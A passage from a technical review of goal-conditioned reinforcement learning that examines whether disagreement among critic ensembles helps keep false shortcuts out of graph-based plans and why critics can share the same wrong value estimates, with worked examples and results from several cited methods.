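In GOAT's ablations, giving uncertain pairs more weight added 4.5 percentage points by itself on unseen goals, less than the gap between the imitation methods and the pessimistic ones. The researchers searched over four values of $k$ and used different ones for different groups of tasks, which may have inflated the gain. They describe the best value as unstable across tasks. The success rate on unseen goals rose from 64.0% with two critics to 66.7% with three and 67.9% with five, then fell to 65.3% with seven.

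This result is compatible with pessimistic goal selection, because GOAT uses disagreement to decide what to study, not which goals to attempt. An agent could train as GOAT does and still decline a user's goal if its critics disagreed too much. At GOAT's success rates, an agent that declined every goal in the 17 unfamiliar tasks would avoid 32 failures in every 100 attempts but give up 68 successes. That is worthwhile only if a failure does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a success does good. If failures are less harmful than that, declining goals can help only if disagreement distinguishes the goals the agent will miss from the other unfamiliar goals, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

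## Can critic disagreement keep false shortcuts out of a plan?

A route planner compares far more predicted distances than an agent that picks a single subgoal, so it has more chances to run into a false shortcut, an edge between two states that only look close. Disagreement within a critic ensemble is one way to find such edges. Other researchers have instead deleted edges that fail in practice or penalized long ones, but nobody appears to have directly compared these methods with ensemble disagreement.

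### Search on the Replay Buffer

Eysenbach and colleagues designed Search on the Replay Buffer for agents that can reach nearby goals but get lost on the way to distant ones. It divides a long trip into short hops between states the agent has already visited:

1. Train a goal-conditioned policy and its critics with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting.
2. Take 1,000 states from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, as the nodes of a graph.
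3. Predict the distance for every ordered pair of nodes. If it is below a cut-off, add an edge of that length from the first node to the second.
4. Connect the current state and the goal to the graph in the same way, and find the shortest path between them.
5. Send the policy to the first node on that path, or straight to the goal if the goal is nearer than that node and within the cut-off. Then plan again from the new state.

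If the graph contains no path, the policy heads straight for the goal, as it would without a planner.

The critics are distributional, meaning that each one predicts the probability that the goal is 0 steps away, 1 step away, 2 steps away and so on, with a last category for all longer distances. Without discounting, an unreachable goal has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network can't output. A distributional critic can assign such a goal to the last category instead. With ordinary critics, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

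The main test used simulated houses, where the agent saw only camera images and the cut-off was 3 steps. The agent reached goals 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success rates of four earlier methods fell quickly with distance. In houses it had never seen, it reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the same policy reached fewer than 20% of the nearer goals and almost none of the farther ones.

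The results depended heavily on the cut-off. If it was too short, the search found no path, and if it was too long, the graph included more pairs whose distance the critics had underestimated.

### Why a search finds the false edges

A graph of 1,000 states has 999,000 ordered pairs. If the critic wrongly places one pair in 10,000 within the cut-off, the graph contains about 100 false shortcuts. If each state also has ten real neighbours within the cut-off, the graph has 10,000 real edges, so about one edge in 100 is a false shortcut. This share is higher than the critic's error rate across all pairs because most pairs are too far apart to be joined.

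The search then selects the false edges because they shorten routes. Suppose a corridor has 1,000 states, each one step from the next, and a single false edge from state 250 to state 750 that looks 3 steps long. This edge shortens the planned route for about 22% of all ordered pairs of start and goal, including many where the agent must first walk away from the goal to reach the edge. An agent following such a plan arrives at state 250 and tries to reach state 750 in 3 steps. When it fails, it plans again from almost the same place with the same graph, and gets the same plan.

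### How five critics can judge an edge

Suppose the true route to a goal has four edges, and all five critics estimate each edge at 5 steps, for a total of 20. A false edge leads directly from the start to the goal, through a wall. The critics estimate its length at 3, 5, 4, 30 and 28 steps, with a standard deviation of 12.3. The cut-off is loose enough to admit any edge the rule doesn't reject.

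| Rule | Length of the false edge | Planned route |
|---|---|---|
| First critic only | 3 | Through the wall |
| Median | 5 | Through the wall |
| Mean | 14 | Through the wall |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 26.3 | True route |
| Maximum | 30 | True route |
| Mean, but drop edges with a standard deviation above 5 | Dropped | True route |

The mean fails here even though two of the five critics' estimates account for the wall. The median does worse because it ignores how far those two estimates are from the other three.

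Taking the maximum lets any single critic reject an edge, so adding critics makes the test stricter. Suppose there are 100 false edges and each critic independently accepts each one with probability 0.6. About 8 would pass five critics, and fewer than one would pass ten. But adding critics also removes more real edges. If each critic independently rejects a real edge 2% of the time, five critics keep 90% of the real edges and ten keep 82%. A 20-edge route would then remain intact only 13% of the time with five critics and 2% with ten. An open floor has many parallel routes, so the planner can lose some edges and still reach the goal. But if the data contain only a few links between two parts of a maze, losing those links may leave no route.

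### What did the ensemble contribute?

Eysenbach and colleagues used three critics with separate weights and took the longest of the predicted distances. The ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% over a single critic for goals at least 10 steps away. This fits the idea that the ensemble removed false shortcuts, since longer plans have more chances to include one.

However, using the critics' average distance worked about as well as using the longest, which surprised the researchers. If the critics' errors are independent, averaging three predictions reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42%, whether or not the critics disagree about an edge. Part of the gain could therefore come from more accurate distances overall rather than from disagreement specifically.

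The short cut-off is another possible explanation. Predicted distances can't fall much below 1 step but can be very long, so a single critic that accounts for a wall raises the average a lot. Suppose two critics put a false edge at 1 step each. With a cut-off of 3, the longest-distance rule rejects the edge if the third critic predicts at least 3 steps, and the average rejects it if the third predicts at least 7, so the rules differ only when the third prediction is between 3 and 7. In these houses, averaging may have given each critic something close to a veto, although it did not in the example with the looser cut-off.

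Using the median instead of the mean could help separate these explanations. The median of three critics also reduces noise, but it doesn't let one critic veto the other two when they are mistaken. If the median did as well as the mean, the gain would more likely come from noise reduction, and if it did much worse, from the veto.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by having the critics share their image-processing layers, but the critics' predictions became highly correlated and the false shortcuts returned. This confirms that the critics have to make different errors. It also leaves open whether disagreement itself keeps false shortcuts out, because averaging, too, helps little when errors are correlated.

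In the example with one false prediction in 10,000, two critics with fully independent errors would both accept the same false edge for only one pair of states in 100 million, so a graph of 1,000 states would almost certainly contain no false edge that both accepted. Real ensembles do much worse, as a harder version of one of the mazes shows.

### Thin walls and clean-up by trial

Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, thinned the walls of a four-room maze. The agent observes only its coordinates, so a critic receives almost identical inputs for two points on opposite sides of a thin wall. Search on the Replay Buffer reached only 28% of its goals, although it used three critics and combined their distances pessimistically. The new method, Sparse Graphical Memory, reached 100% with the same kind of critics combined in the same way, so the improvement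 came from how it built and corrected the graph.

Sparse Graphical Memory first removes redundant states. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are interchangeable if they are about equally far from everything else, both as starting points and as destinations:

$$\max_{w}\,|d(s_1,w)-d(s_2,w)| \le \tau, \qquad \max_{w}\,|d(w,s_1)-d(w,s_2)| \le \tau.$$

Emmons and colleagues call this two-way consistency and illustrate it with a bottle at the edge of a table. An image of the bottle about to fall looks much like an image of it standing, but the agent can't get from the first state back to the second, so the method keeps both. If the method merges only consistent states, a shortest path with $k$ edges becomes at most $2k\tau$ longer. This bound is loose in practice. In the four-room maze, $\tau$ was 5 steps and no edge was longer than 10, so a ten-edge path of the maximum length, 100 steps, could grow to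 200 and still be within the bound.

Fewer nodes mean far fewer pairs whose distances the critics can get wrong, and keeping only each node's five nearest successors removes more false edges. Two-way consistency can't remove them all because it relies on the same predicted distances. If a critic wrongly connects a state to a distant room, that state looks different from its real neighbours, so two-way consistency may keep it.

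In the last stage, clean-up, the agent heads for random goals. Whenever it can't get from one node to the next, it deletes that edge and plans again. A trial in the four-room maze lasts at most 30 steps, so testing all 999,000 pairs in a 1,000-state graph once could take about 30 million steps. Testing five edges per node would take at most 150,000.

In a second environment, with camera images and larger spaces, Emmons and colleagues measured success before and after a million steps of clean-up:

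| How the method chose its nodes | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| By visual similarity | 31.8% | 77.0% |
| By two-way consistency | 38.2% | 92.9% |

Choosing better nodes helped only a little at first, and most of the gain came from testing the edges. In the thin-walled maze, Search on the Replay Buffer also had 400,000 steps of clean-up, but its denser graph had too many errors to correct in that time.

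An offline agent can't use this method. Clean-up also deletes real edges that the policy can't follow reliably. That is reasonable while the policy stays the same, but the graph will lack useful routes if the policy later improves.

Look-alike places were harder to handle. In a maze from a first-person video game, many walls that are far apart look the same, and a planner without safeguards used these false matches as shortcuts. Emmons and colleagues had a single distance model compare up to 25 pairs of neighbouring images and took the longest distance. This applies the ensemble's pessimistic rule to different images instead of different critics. It removed only some of the false shortcuts, and the agent still reached just 26% of the farthest goals after 114,000 steps of clean-up.

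### Letting the graph set its own cut-off

*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) uses a graph to correct values rather than to choose subgoals. The agent first explores without a goal and then has to reach goals without further practice. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival, so the value of a state at distance $d$ from the goal is $\gamma^d$, and multiplying the values along a path adds up the distances. The method finds the shortest path from a state to the goal and replaces the critic's direct estimate with the product of the values along that path. The agent then uses a learned model of its environment to simulate sequences of 10 or 15 actions and picks the one that ends in the state with the highest corrected value.

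Before the search, the method deletes long edges. It chooses the strictest cut-off that still leaves a path from the current state to the goal, so the designer doesn't have to tune it. In the example with five critics, the true route needs edges with a mean distance of 5 steps, so the cut-off settles at 5 and removes the false edge, which has a mean of 14. With only the first critic, which puts the false edge at 3 steps, the rule makes matters worse. An edge of 3 steps is enough to connect the start to the goal, so the cut-off tightens to 3 and deletes the true route. The automatic cut-off therefore protects least against the false edges that look shortest.

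The table compares success rates with and without the graph. All the agents learned values with the same method and planned with a learned model.

| Task | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 30.1% | 70.5% |
| Pressing buttons in order | 23.2% | 41.0% |
| Pushing an object | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Kitchen tasks | 37.9% | 36.5% |

The graph helped with the two longer tasks, and the small losses on the other two are within the uncertainty of the results. Part of the gain came from Bagatella and Martius favouring rarely visited states when they chose the nodes. When they sampled nodes uniformly from the data instead, success on the long tasks fell sharply. They note that if the data are very sparse, the cut-off may have to be so loose that inaccurate edges remain.

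### Making long edges expensive

The Test-Time Graph Search of Opryshko and colleagues keeps every edge but makes long ones very expensive. It takes a trained policy and its value function, leaves both unchanged, and plans over recorded states. An edge with predicted distance $D$ gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D < \tau,\\ D \cdot 1000^{D/\tau} & \text{if } D \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

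With $\tau = 24$, an edge of 23 steps has a weight of 23, one of 24 steps has a weight of 24,000, and one of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The search takes a long edge only if no chain of short edges leads to the goal, or if the chain would need about a thousand edges. The agent then heads for the farthest node on the route that it expects to reach within a second limit, usually $2\tau$.

The success rates below are percentages for the largest OGBench mazes, with data from short trips that the agent has to join together. HIQL uses a fixed time scale for subgoals, GCIQL is a goal-conditioned version of IQL, and QRL learns distances directly.

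| Maze | HIQL alone | HIQL with search | GCIQL alone | GCIQL with search | QRL alone | QRL with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 55.3 | 93.2 |
| Ant | 1.4 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 2.0 | 52.2 |
| Humanoid | 4.4 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

A single value function, or the average of two value outputs in HIQL, can thus support long plans without any measure of disagreement. But the method doesn't always help. On four robot-arm and puzzle tasks, success rose by at most 2 percentage points. QRL's success in a medium-sized ant maze fell from 62.0% to 40.1%, although Opryshko and colleagues describe the search as safe to try because it falls back on the original policy when it can't find a good plan.

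Deleting edges longer than $\tau$ was much less reliable than penalising them. The table shows HIQL's success rates under both rules and how often deletion left no path between start and goal.

| Maze and data | Soft penalty | Hard cut-off | Episodes without a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant point maze, short trips | 81% | 66% | 25% |
| Giant ant maze, short trips | 79% | 2% | 99% |
| Giant humanoid maze, short trips | 78% | 14% | 84% |
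| Giant ant maze, long trips | 66% | 67% | 11% |
| Large ant maze, random exploration | 27% | 53% | 0% |

A hard cut-off fails when the value function overestimates the length of a link that every route needs, because it deletes that link. The soft penalty leaves the link available as a last resort. The apparent exception in the last row may well be due to chance. Deletion always left a path on that task, and the soft penalty would also have chosen a path of short edges, so the two rules should have produced nearly the same plans. Success on this task also varied by more than 30 percentage points between seeds.

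These results are weaker evidence against hard cut-offs in general. Opryshko and colleagues don't report tuning the cut-off separately for deletion, and they didn't test Bagatella and Martius's automatic cut-off, which can't disconnect the start from the goal. The soft penalty also needs tuning. For HIQL in the giant ant maze, doubling both $\tau$ and the subgoal limit lowered success from 78.6% to 19.0% in one experiment, though the same doubled settings gave 48% success in another.

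The penalty depends only on predicted length, not on disagreement. It steers the search away from long edges, where the value function is least reliable, but not from a false shortcut that looks short. In the example with five critics, the false edge has a mean predicted length of 14 steps. With $\tau = 24$ it gets no penalty, and the plan goes through the wall.

The OGBench mazes may contain few false edges of this kind. Opryshko and colleagues replaced HIQL's predicted distances with the straight-line distance between body positions, which ignores walls. Success was still 83.0% in the giant point maze, 60.2% in the ant maze and 72.6% in the humanoid maze. This can work if the walls are thick compared with a short hop, because two nearby points are then usually on the same side of a wall. In the four-room maze, the walls were thin enough that nearby points could be on opposite sides, so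 the soft penalty's success in OGBench may not carry over to it.

A simpler planner that joins each state to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a straight line failed in both ways. In the humanoid maze, using 5 neighbours left no path in 64% of episodes. Using 50 always left a path, but so many edges crossed walls that only 3% of episodes succeeded. The best setting was 10 neighbours in the humanoid maze, where 59% of episodes succeeded, and 20 in the ant maze.

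### Two checks on the predicted distances

Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether the predicted distances were consistent with each other. By the triangle inequality, the shortest trip from $a$ to $c$ can't take longer than going from $a$ to $b$ and then to $c$. Among random triples of states, HIQL and GCIQL violated this rule 0.2 to 5.6% of the time, by an average of 575 to 588 steps. When all three distances were below $\tau$, they violated it 8 to 13% of the time, but by an average of only 1.2 to 3.1 steps. QRL's violations averaged at most 0.002 steps in either case.

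Opryshko and colleagues conclude that triangle-inequality violations barely distort planning over short edges. But they sampled only nearby triples, which leaves out the ones most likely to reveal a false shortcut. Suppose the critic estimates 3 steps for a false edge from $a$ to $b$, 5 steps for a real edge from $b$ to $c$, and the correct 60 steps for the direct trip from $a$ to $c$. This triple violates the triangle inequality by 52 steps, but with $\tau = 24$ it isn't in the sample, because the 60-step distance exceeds $\tau$. The small violations in the sample are therefore weak evidence about how many short edges are false.

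Another check predicts whether the search is likely to help, without running the agent. It divides the longest predicted hop in the plan by the predicted distance of the whole trip:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{longest predicted hop}}{\hat{d}(s_0,g)}.$$

If $\rho$ is high, the data contain too few intermediate states to divide the trip into short hops. With GCIQL, $\rho$ was 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and 0.46 to 0.62 on the robot-arm and puzzle tasks, where the search barely helped. A threshold of about 0.4 separated the two groups. The giant humanoid maze was an exception. Its $\rho$ was only 0.11, but the search didn't help because GCIQL's policy couldn't reliably make even short trips.

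A low ratio doesn't rule out false shortcuts. Suppose a plan for a trip of 100 steps has 20 hops of 5 steps each. The ratio is 0.05 whether all 20 hops are real or one of them passes through a wall.

### What a fair comparison would need

Existing experiments compare whole systems. Emmons and colleagues changed both the choice of nodes and the number of edges, and Opryshko and colleagues combined their penalty with a new way to select subgoals. A test of whether disagreement helps should keep the critics, policy, nodes and trips fixed and change only the rule for weighting or deleting edges. The rules to compare include a single critic, the median, the mean, the maximum, a limit on the standard deviation and the soft penalty on length.

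The test also needs a control that deletes the same number of edges, chosen at random from those of similar predicted length. Critics tend to disagree more about distant pairs, so a limit on disagreement may work mainly by removing long edges. If the limit does no better than this control, a length penalty with one critic could work as well.

Any rule can avoid false shortcuts by deleting nearly every edge. Researchers should therefore vary each rule's strictness and plot the share of plans that contain a false edge against the share of trips left without a path. The better rule produces fewer plans with false edges when the same share of trips has no path. In a simulator, researchers can identify false edges from the map. They should evaluate clean-up by trial separately and report the number of practice steps, since it uses information that an offline agent can't get.

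Only errors that change the agent's choice do harm, so the test should count false edges in the chosen plans, not in the whole graph. Zhang (2026), in *Planner-Admissible Graph-PDE Value Extensions for Sparse Goal-Conditioned Planning*, proves a related result for a planner that always moves to the neighbouring node with the shortest estimated route to the goal. The planner will reach the goal if, at every node it visits, the errors in the neighbours' estimated distances to the goal are less than half the gap between the best choice and the next best. If the best route from a node takes 20 steps and the next best takes 26, errors below 3 steps can't change the choice. Zhang assumes that the edges are real, so the theorem doesn't cover false shortcuts.

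The test should also separate bad plans from bad execution. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) builds a graph from recorded transitions and visual similarity, without a value function. In its experiments, several goal-reaching policies received waypoints from a graph already checked for shortcuts, yet they still did far worse than the paper's own planner. Those policies had trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might have helped. Still, a perfect pruning rule may hardly raise the success rate of a weak policy, so the share of plans with false edges should be reported alongside the success rate.

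The mazes should include both thick and thin walls. Their outcomes should not be random, because the path mirages described by Bae and colleagues can spoil a plan even when every edge is real. Each rule should also run on the same trained critics, because success in the giant mazes often varied by 10 to 13 percentage points between seeds. With eight separate seeds per rule, the difference between two rules would have a standard error of 5 to 7 points, enough to hide a modest benefit.

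A promising option would be to combine disagreement with the soft penalty by replacing $D$ with the pessimistic distance $\mu + \beta\sigma$. In the example with five critics, $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 24$ would give the false edge a weight of about 51,000, compared with 20 for the whole true route. The search could still use a real link that every route needed, even if the critics disagreed about it just as much. Opryshko and colleagues leave combining several distance estimates to future work, but a first test with HIQL would take almost no extra work because it already has two value outputs. They average these outputs, and the planner could instead use the longer of the two distances. Neither version would remove a false edge that every critic rates as short.

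## When do all the critics agree on the same wrong value?

A pessimistic rule works only if at least one critic's estimate is roughly right. When all the critics underestimate a distance by a similar amount, they agree, and the rule doesn't keep the agent from acting on the error. Such agreement can come from the critics' starting values, their training loss, gaps in the data, or the way neural networks extrapolate. Making the critics more varied helps with only some of these causes.

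### Why the spread cannot show a shared error

In Afrin and Shihab's model, each critic's error has a part shared by all critics and an individual part. The shared part cancels when each critic is compared with the critics' mean, so the critics' disagreement is the same whether the shared part is 0 or 40 steps.

Now take many inputs and let every critic's error average zero over them, with standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two critics. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the expected squared error of the mean of $N$ such predictors. The expected variance among the critics follows from the same assumptions:

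$$\text{squared error of the mean} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}, \qquad \text{variance among critics} = s^2(1-\rho).$$

With $s = 5$ steps, $\rho = 0.9$ and five critics, the variance among the critics is 2.5, a standard deviation of about 1.6 steps. The squared error of their mean is 23, a typical error of about 4.8 steps. (The variance here divides by $N-1$. Dividing by $N$, as in the earlier formula for $\sigma$, gives 2.0.)

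| Correlation between critics | Disagreement | Typical error of the mean, 5 critics | Typical error of the mean, 50 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The ensemble that looks most certain is the least accurate. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of judges, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of critics and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, five critics are equivalent to 1.09 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.11. If the critics also make every distance 10 steps too short on average, the typical error rises to $\sqrt{100+23} \approx 11$ steps, while the disagreement stays at 1.6.

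This makes the weight $\beta$ in a pessimistic estimate hard to choose. To lower the estimate by one typical error of the mean, an agent with five critics needs $\beta = 0.45$ if their errors are independent, 3.0 if the correlation is 0.9, and 7 with the 10-step bias as well. A designer can fit $\beta$ to recorded data, but the correlation may be higher where data are missing.

A more sophisticated statistic than the standard deviation wouldn't help either. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't identify a shared error, because adding any function to the true values and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Likewise, five critics might all predict 8 steps when the path is clear and takes 8 steps, or when a wall forces a detour of 40 steps. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measurement or an assumption about how true distances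 behave.

Measuring the correlation between critics' errors would still leave some doubt about how often they all fail together. Afrin and Shihab cite Chen's result that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. For example, three critics could each be badly wrong on 10% of inputs, and any two of them wrong together on 1%, as if they were independent. All three could then be wrong together on anything from 0 to 1% of inputs, while full independence would give 0.1%.

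### CARE-VI and its uncertainty floor

Zou and colleagues state the same limit for CARE-VI, an online method they tested on simulated running and hopping robots. To compute a training target, CARE-VI proposes several actions for the next state and ranks them using two critics, the selectors. Each action's score is the mean of the selectors' two values minus a multiple of the absolute difference $d$ between those values. A third critic, the evaluator, helps pick the winning action and supplies its value, which CARE-VI caps at the selectors' mean.

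The method treats the random error in an action's score as having a variance of at most

$$\frac{d^2}{4} + \varepsilon^2.$$

Here $d/2$ is the standard deviation of the two selectors' estimates, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed floor. Without the floor, the estimated uncertainty would be zero whenever the two selectors agreed exactly. In a controlled check, Zou and colleagues gave each selector independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the noise in their mean had a standard deviation of about 0.035, which a floor of 0.05 covers. The floor also worked in a version with noise common to both selectors.

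But the floor is the same for every action, so it can't show where a shared error is large. It also covers only random fluctuation around the score's expected value. It doesn't include a bias that both selectors would have in every training run, because that bias shifts the expected value itself.

A second test gave the selectors such a bias. The true value of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 was $1-a^2$, so the best action was 0, with a value of 1. Both selectors overestimated the value of actions near 0.55, one by up to 0.45 and the other by up to 0.225, while the evaluator overestimated actions near −0.55 by up to 0.12. At 0.55 the true value is 0.70, but the first selector's estimate is 1.15, which ranks that action above the best one. Even the selectors' mean is slightly above 1. Subtracting the difference between their estimates lowers the score to 0.81, and over 300 runs the rule with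 this subtraction chose actions much closer to the best one. Using the evaluator's value in the targets kept their accumulated error near zero, even when the first selector alone chose the action.

Disagreement helped in this test because one selector's error was twice the other's. If both selectors had overrated the action by 0.3375, their mean would have been the same but their difference would have been zero, and the cautious rule would have picked the bad action. The evaluator would still have valued that action at about 0.70, because its own error was elsewhere. The evaluator's errors are less certain to be separate from the selectors' in the full algorithm, where all three critics learn from the same targets and stored experience. CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three base algorithms and four robots, with three seeds each, but returns don't measure how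 much shared error remained.

### Goals that no recorded route reaches

One source of shared error in goal-reaching is the choice of training pairs. Basic hindsight relabelling pairs each state only with later states of the same trajectory. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining pairs into connected and unconnected ones. A pair is connected if a chain of recorded steps leads from the state to the goal, even if the chain switches between trajectories, and unconnected otherwise.

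They illustrate the danger with four states. The data contain steps from $s_1$ to $s_2$, from $s_2$ to the goal $g$, and from $s_1$ to $s_3$. No recorded route leads from $s_3$ to $g$. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the correct value of $s_1$ is −2. But training never corrects the value of $s_3$. If that value starts at 0, TD learning gives $s_1$ a value of $-1 + 0 = -1$, and the agent heads for $s_3$.

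This gap resembles the one in Zanger and colleagues' chain, where two critics started at −2 and −6 and their disagreement revealed the missing data. So an unconnected pair doesn't always produce a shared error, but it does when the critics start at similar, overly high values. They usually do, because neural networks generally start with outputs near 0, and with a reward of −1 per step, 0 is the value of having already reached the goal.

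Suppose five critics start with values of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for $s_3$. After training, their values for going from $s_1$ to $s_3$ have a mean of −0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Even with $\beta = 4$, the pessimistic estimate is −1.93, which is better than the real route's value of −2.

Discounting does little to contain the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unreachable goal should have a value of −100. If a trajectory ends in a state whose value has stayed at 0, the state 20 steps before the end gets a value of −18.2, so the goal looks 20 steps away. Ke, Lin and colleagues bound this spread with

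$$\zeta_k(s,g) \le \delta_k(s,g) + \gamma \max_{a,s'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',g),$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of training and $\delta_k$ is the error made in fitting the latest target. The bound permits large errors to spread, and the four-state example shows that they can.

If the agent instead earns 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an output near 0 means that the goal is very far away, so an untrained pair initially looks unreachable. Training on other pairs can still raise its value, but the initial outputs no longer bias all the critics towards overestimating it.

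Random goals don't fully solve the problem, because they also create unconnected pairs and there are too many pairs to cover. A dataset of a million states has a trillion ordered pairs, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* notes that covering all combinations by uniform sampling would take an intractably large dataset. In tests by Ke, Lin and colleagues, raising the share of random goals made GCIVL, a standard method, perform worse even in a maze where the data already contained whole routes.

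### CGCIVL: a penalty with a safeguard

The method that Ke, Lin and colleagues propose, CGCIVL, pushes down the values of randomly drawn state-goal pairs while TD learning corrects the pairs that the data support. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of training goals come from the state's own trajectory and the rest from the whole dataset. In their analysis, the penalty on a pair in each round is proportional to

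$$\eta\,\frac{p_{\text{rand}}(g)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{traj}}(g \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{rand}}(g)},$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength and the two probabilities say how often $g$ is drawn from the whole dataset and from the trajectory. Take a dataset of a million states, a trajectory with 1,000 later states and $\alpha = 0.7$. The ratio is about 0.0014 for a goal on the same trajectory and 3.3 for any other goal, more than 2,000 times as much.

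The penalty also applies to pairs that are connected across trajectories. CGCIVL protects them with a second network, a quasimetric, whose distances obey the triangle inequality by construction. If the data support distances of 10 steps from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and 15 from $s_2$ to $g$, this network's distance from $s_1$ to $g$ can't exceed 25. CGCIVL trains an ordinary network by TD learning, copies its values into the quasimetric network while applying the penalty there, and then pulls the ordinary network towards the quasimetric one on random pairs.

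The table gives success rates in per cent in mazes where the agent must join short trips.

| Maze | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large point maze | 12 | 84 | 13 | 98 |
| Giant point maze | 0 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| Giant ant maze | 0 | 0 | 25 | 36 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |

HIQL is the fairest comparison, since CGCIVL also uses HIQL's two-level policy. In the giant point mazes, CGCIVL struggled without the penalty and also did worse when the penalty was too strong. Removing the quasimetric network hurt performance most on data from short trips. CGCIVL did much worse than GCIQL on one puzzle task, reaching 13% compared with 95%.

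These results support the diagnosis only indirectly. Ke, Lin and colleagues mapped GCIVL's values in the giant point maze and found them nearly flat at around −200 far from the goal. If $\gamma$ is 0.995, a common setting for such mazes, −200 is the value of an unreachable goal, so the map shows that distant states have nearly the same value, not that their values are too high. They also didn't train an ensemble, so their results don't show how often several critics would agree on the overestimates.

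### Luck mistaken for skill

In an environment with randomness, critics can share an error even where the data are plentiful. Consider a route that takes 5 steps with probability 0.1 and 50 steps otherwise, so that the average is 45.5. A critic trained with the expectile loss described earlier gives a weight of $\kappa$ to outcomes better than its estimate and $1-\kappa$ to worse ones. Ignoring discounting, its predicted distance $m$ satisfies

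$$0.1\,\kappa\,(m-5) = 0.9\,(1-\kappa)\,(50-m).$$

| $\kappa$ | Predicted steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.7 | 40.7 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 |
| 0.99 | 8.8 |
| 0.999 | 5.4 |

As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the prediction approaches the 5 steps of a lucky outcome. The errors add up when a route contains several gambles. With three gambles in a row and $\kappa = 0.9$, the critic predicts 82.5 steps while the average is 136.5, although the chance of being lucky all three times is one in a thousand.

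As in the earlier black-hole example, more data doesn't help. With thousands of recorded trips, every critic converges to 27.5 steps, which is 18 too few, so the disagreement disappears.

In OGBench mazes with black holes, Bae and colleagues built a graph whose edge lengths came from an expectile-trained value function. The planner sent the agent through the black holes, along routes that succeeded only about 33% of the time. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose one of three exits leads to the next waypoint in one step and the other two lead to places from which the agent can't return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value corresponds to a distance of about 110 steps, so a planner using the average would look for another route. With an expectile of $\kappa = 0.9$, the predicted distance is only 21 steps.

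Bae and colleagues' method, Branch-aware Graph Planning, identifies states from which recorded trajectories branch unpredictably. It evaluates an edge by everywhere the agent may end up, and avoids edges that could leave the agent unable to reach the goal. In the ant mazes with black holes, its success rate was 91.2%, but fell to 44.3% when the researchers restored the value-based edges. The two kinds of edge differ in more than how they treat luck, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the expectile loss.

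CGCIVL's scores suggest that unconnected pairs and luck are separate problems. On data from short trips in the point mazes, it scored 98% in the large layout and 81% in the giant one, but only 37% in the one with black holes. HIQL failed on short-trip data in an ant maze without black holes. When Bae and colleagues added black holes, its score rose to about 33% because the agent sometimes landed in the right place by chance.

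### Narrow data and similar networks

The MSG experiments suggested that disagreement is an unreliable guide when the data show only good behaviour, and a later study shows how much performance can suffer as a result. In *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025) trained ten critics together with a policy that maximises value, and separately trained a policy that imitates the data. At each step, the agent takes the value-maximising policy's action only if its median value, minus a multiple of the critics' standard deviation, is at least the median value of the imitating policy's action. If disagreement rises whenever the value-maximising policy chooses badly, the agent should do about as well as imitation alone. The table shows scores on data from expert robots, where 100 is roughly expert level.

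| Robot | Value-maximising policy alone | With switching | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 75.5 | 94.7 | 92.6 |
| Walker | 26.7 | 105.4 | 108.2 |
| Hopper | 5.3 | 37.8 | 110.6 |

The rule worked for the first two robots, but on the hopper it lost about two thirds of the score despite having a nearly perfect fallback. The hopper score is uncertain by about 34 points either way, but even the top of that range is well below imitation's score. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the narrow hopper data made the critics overconfident outside the data, so their disagreement was a poorer signal. They note that EDAC's forced diversity can reduce the problem, but it lowers performance on other datasets and requires more computation.

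The critics of a goal-reaching agent can also agree on a wrong value. If every recorded trip runs along an open corridor at one step per metre, all the critics may predict about 12 steps to a goal 12 metres away, even when the goal is behind a wall that appears in none of the trips.

It is less clear how much similarity between the networks contributes. Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks to reproduce a sine wave, with different widths, starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. The similarity of their outputs rose from 0% to 98%. But both networks were learning the same correct answer, so this doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes elsewhere. In a video game, returns were higher at two points in training when a pair of critics had dissimilar internal representations than at two points when the representations were similar. Four points from one run are weak evidence,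 and poor returns could have narrowed the data and made the critics more alike.

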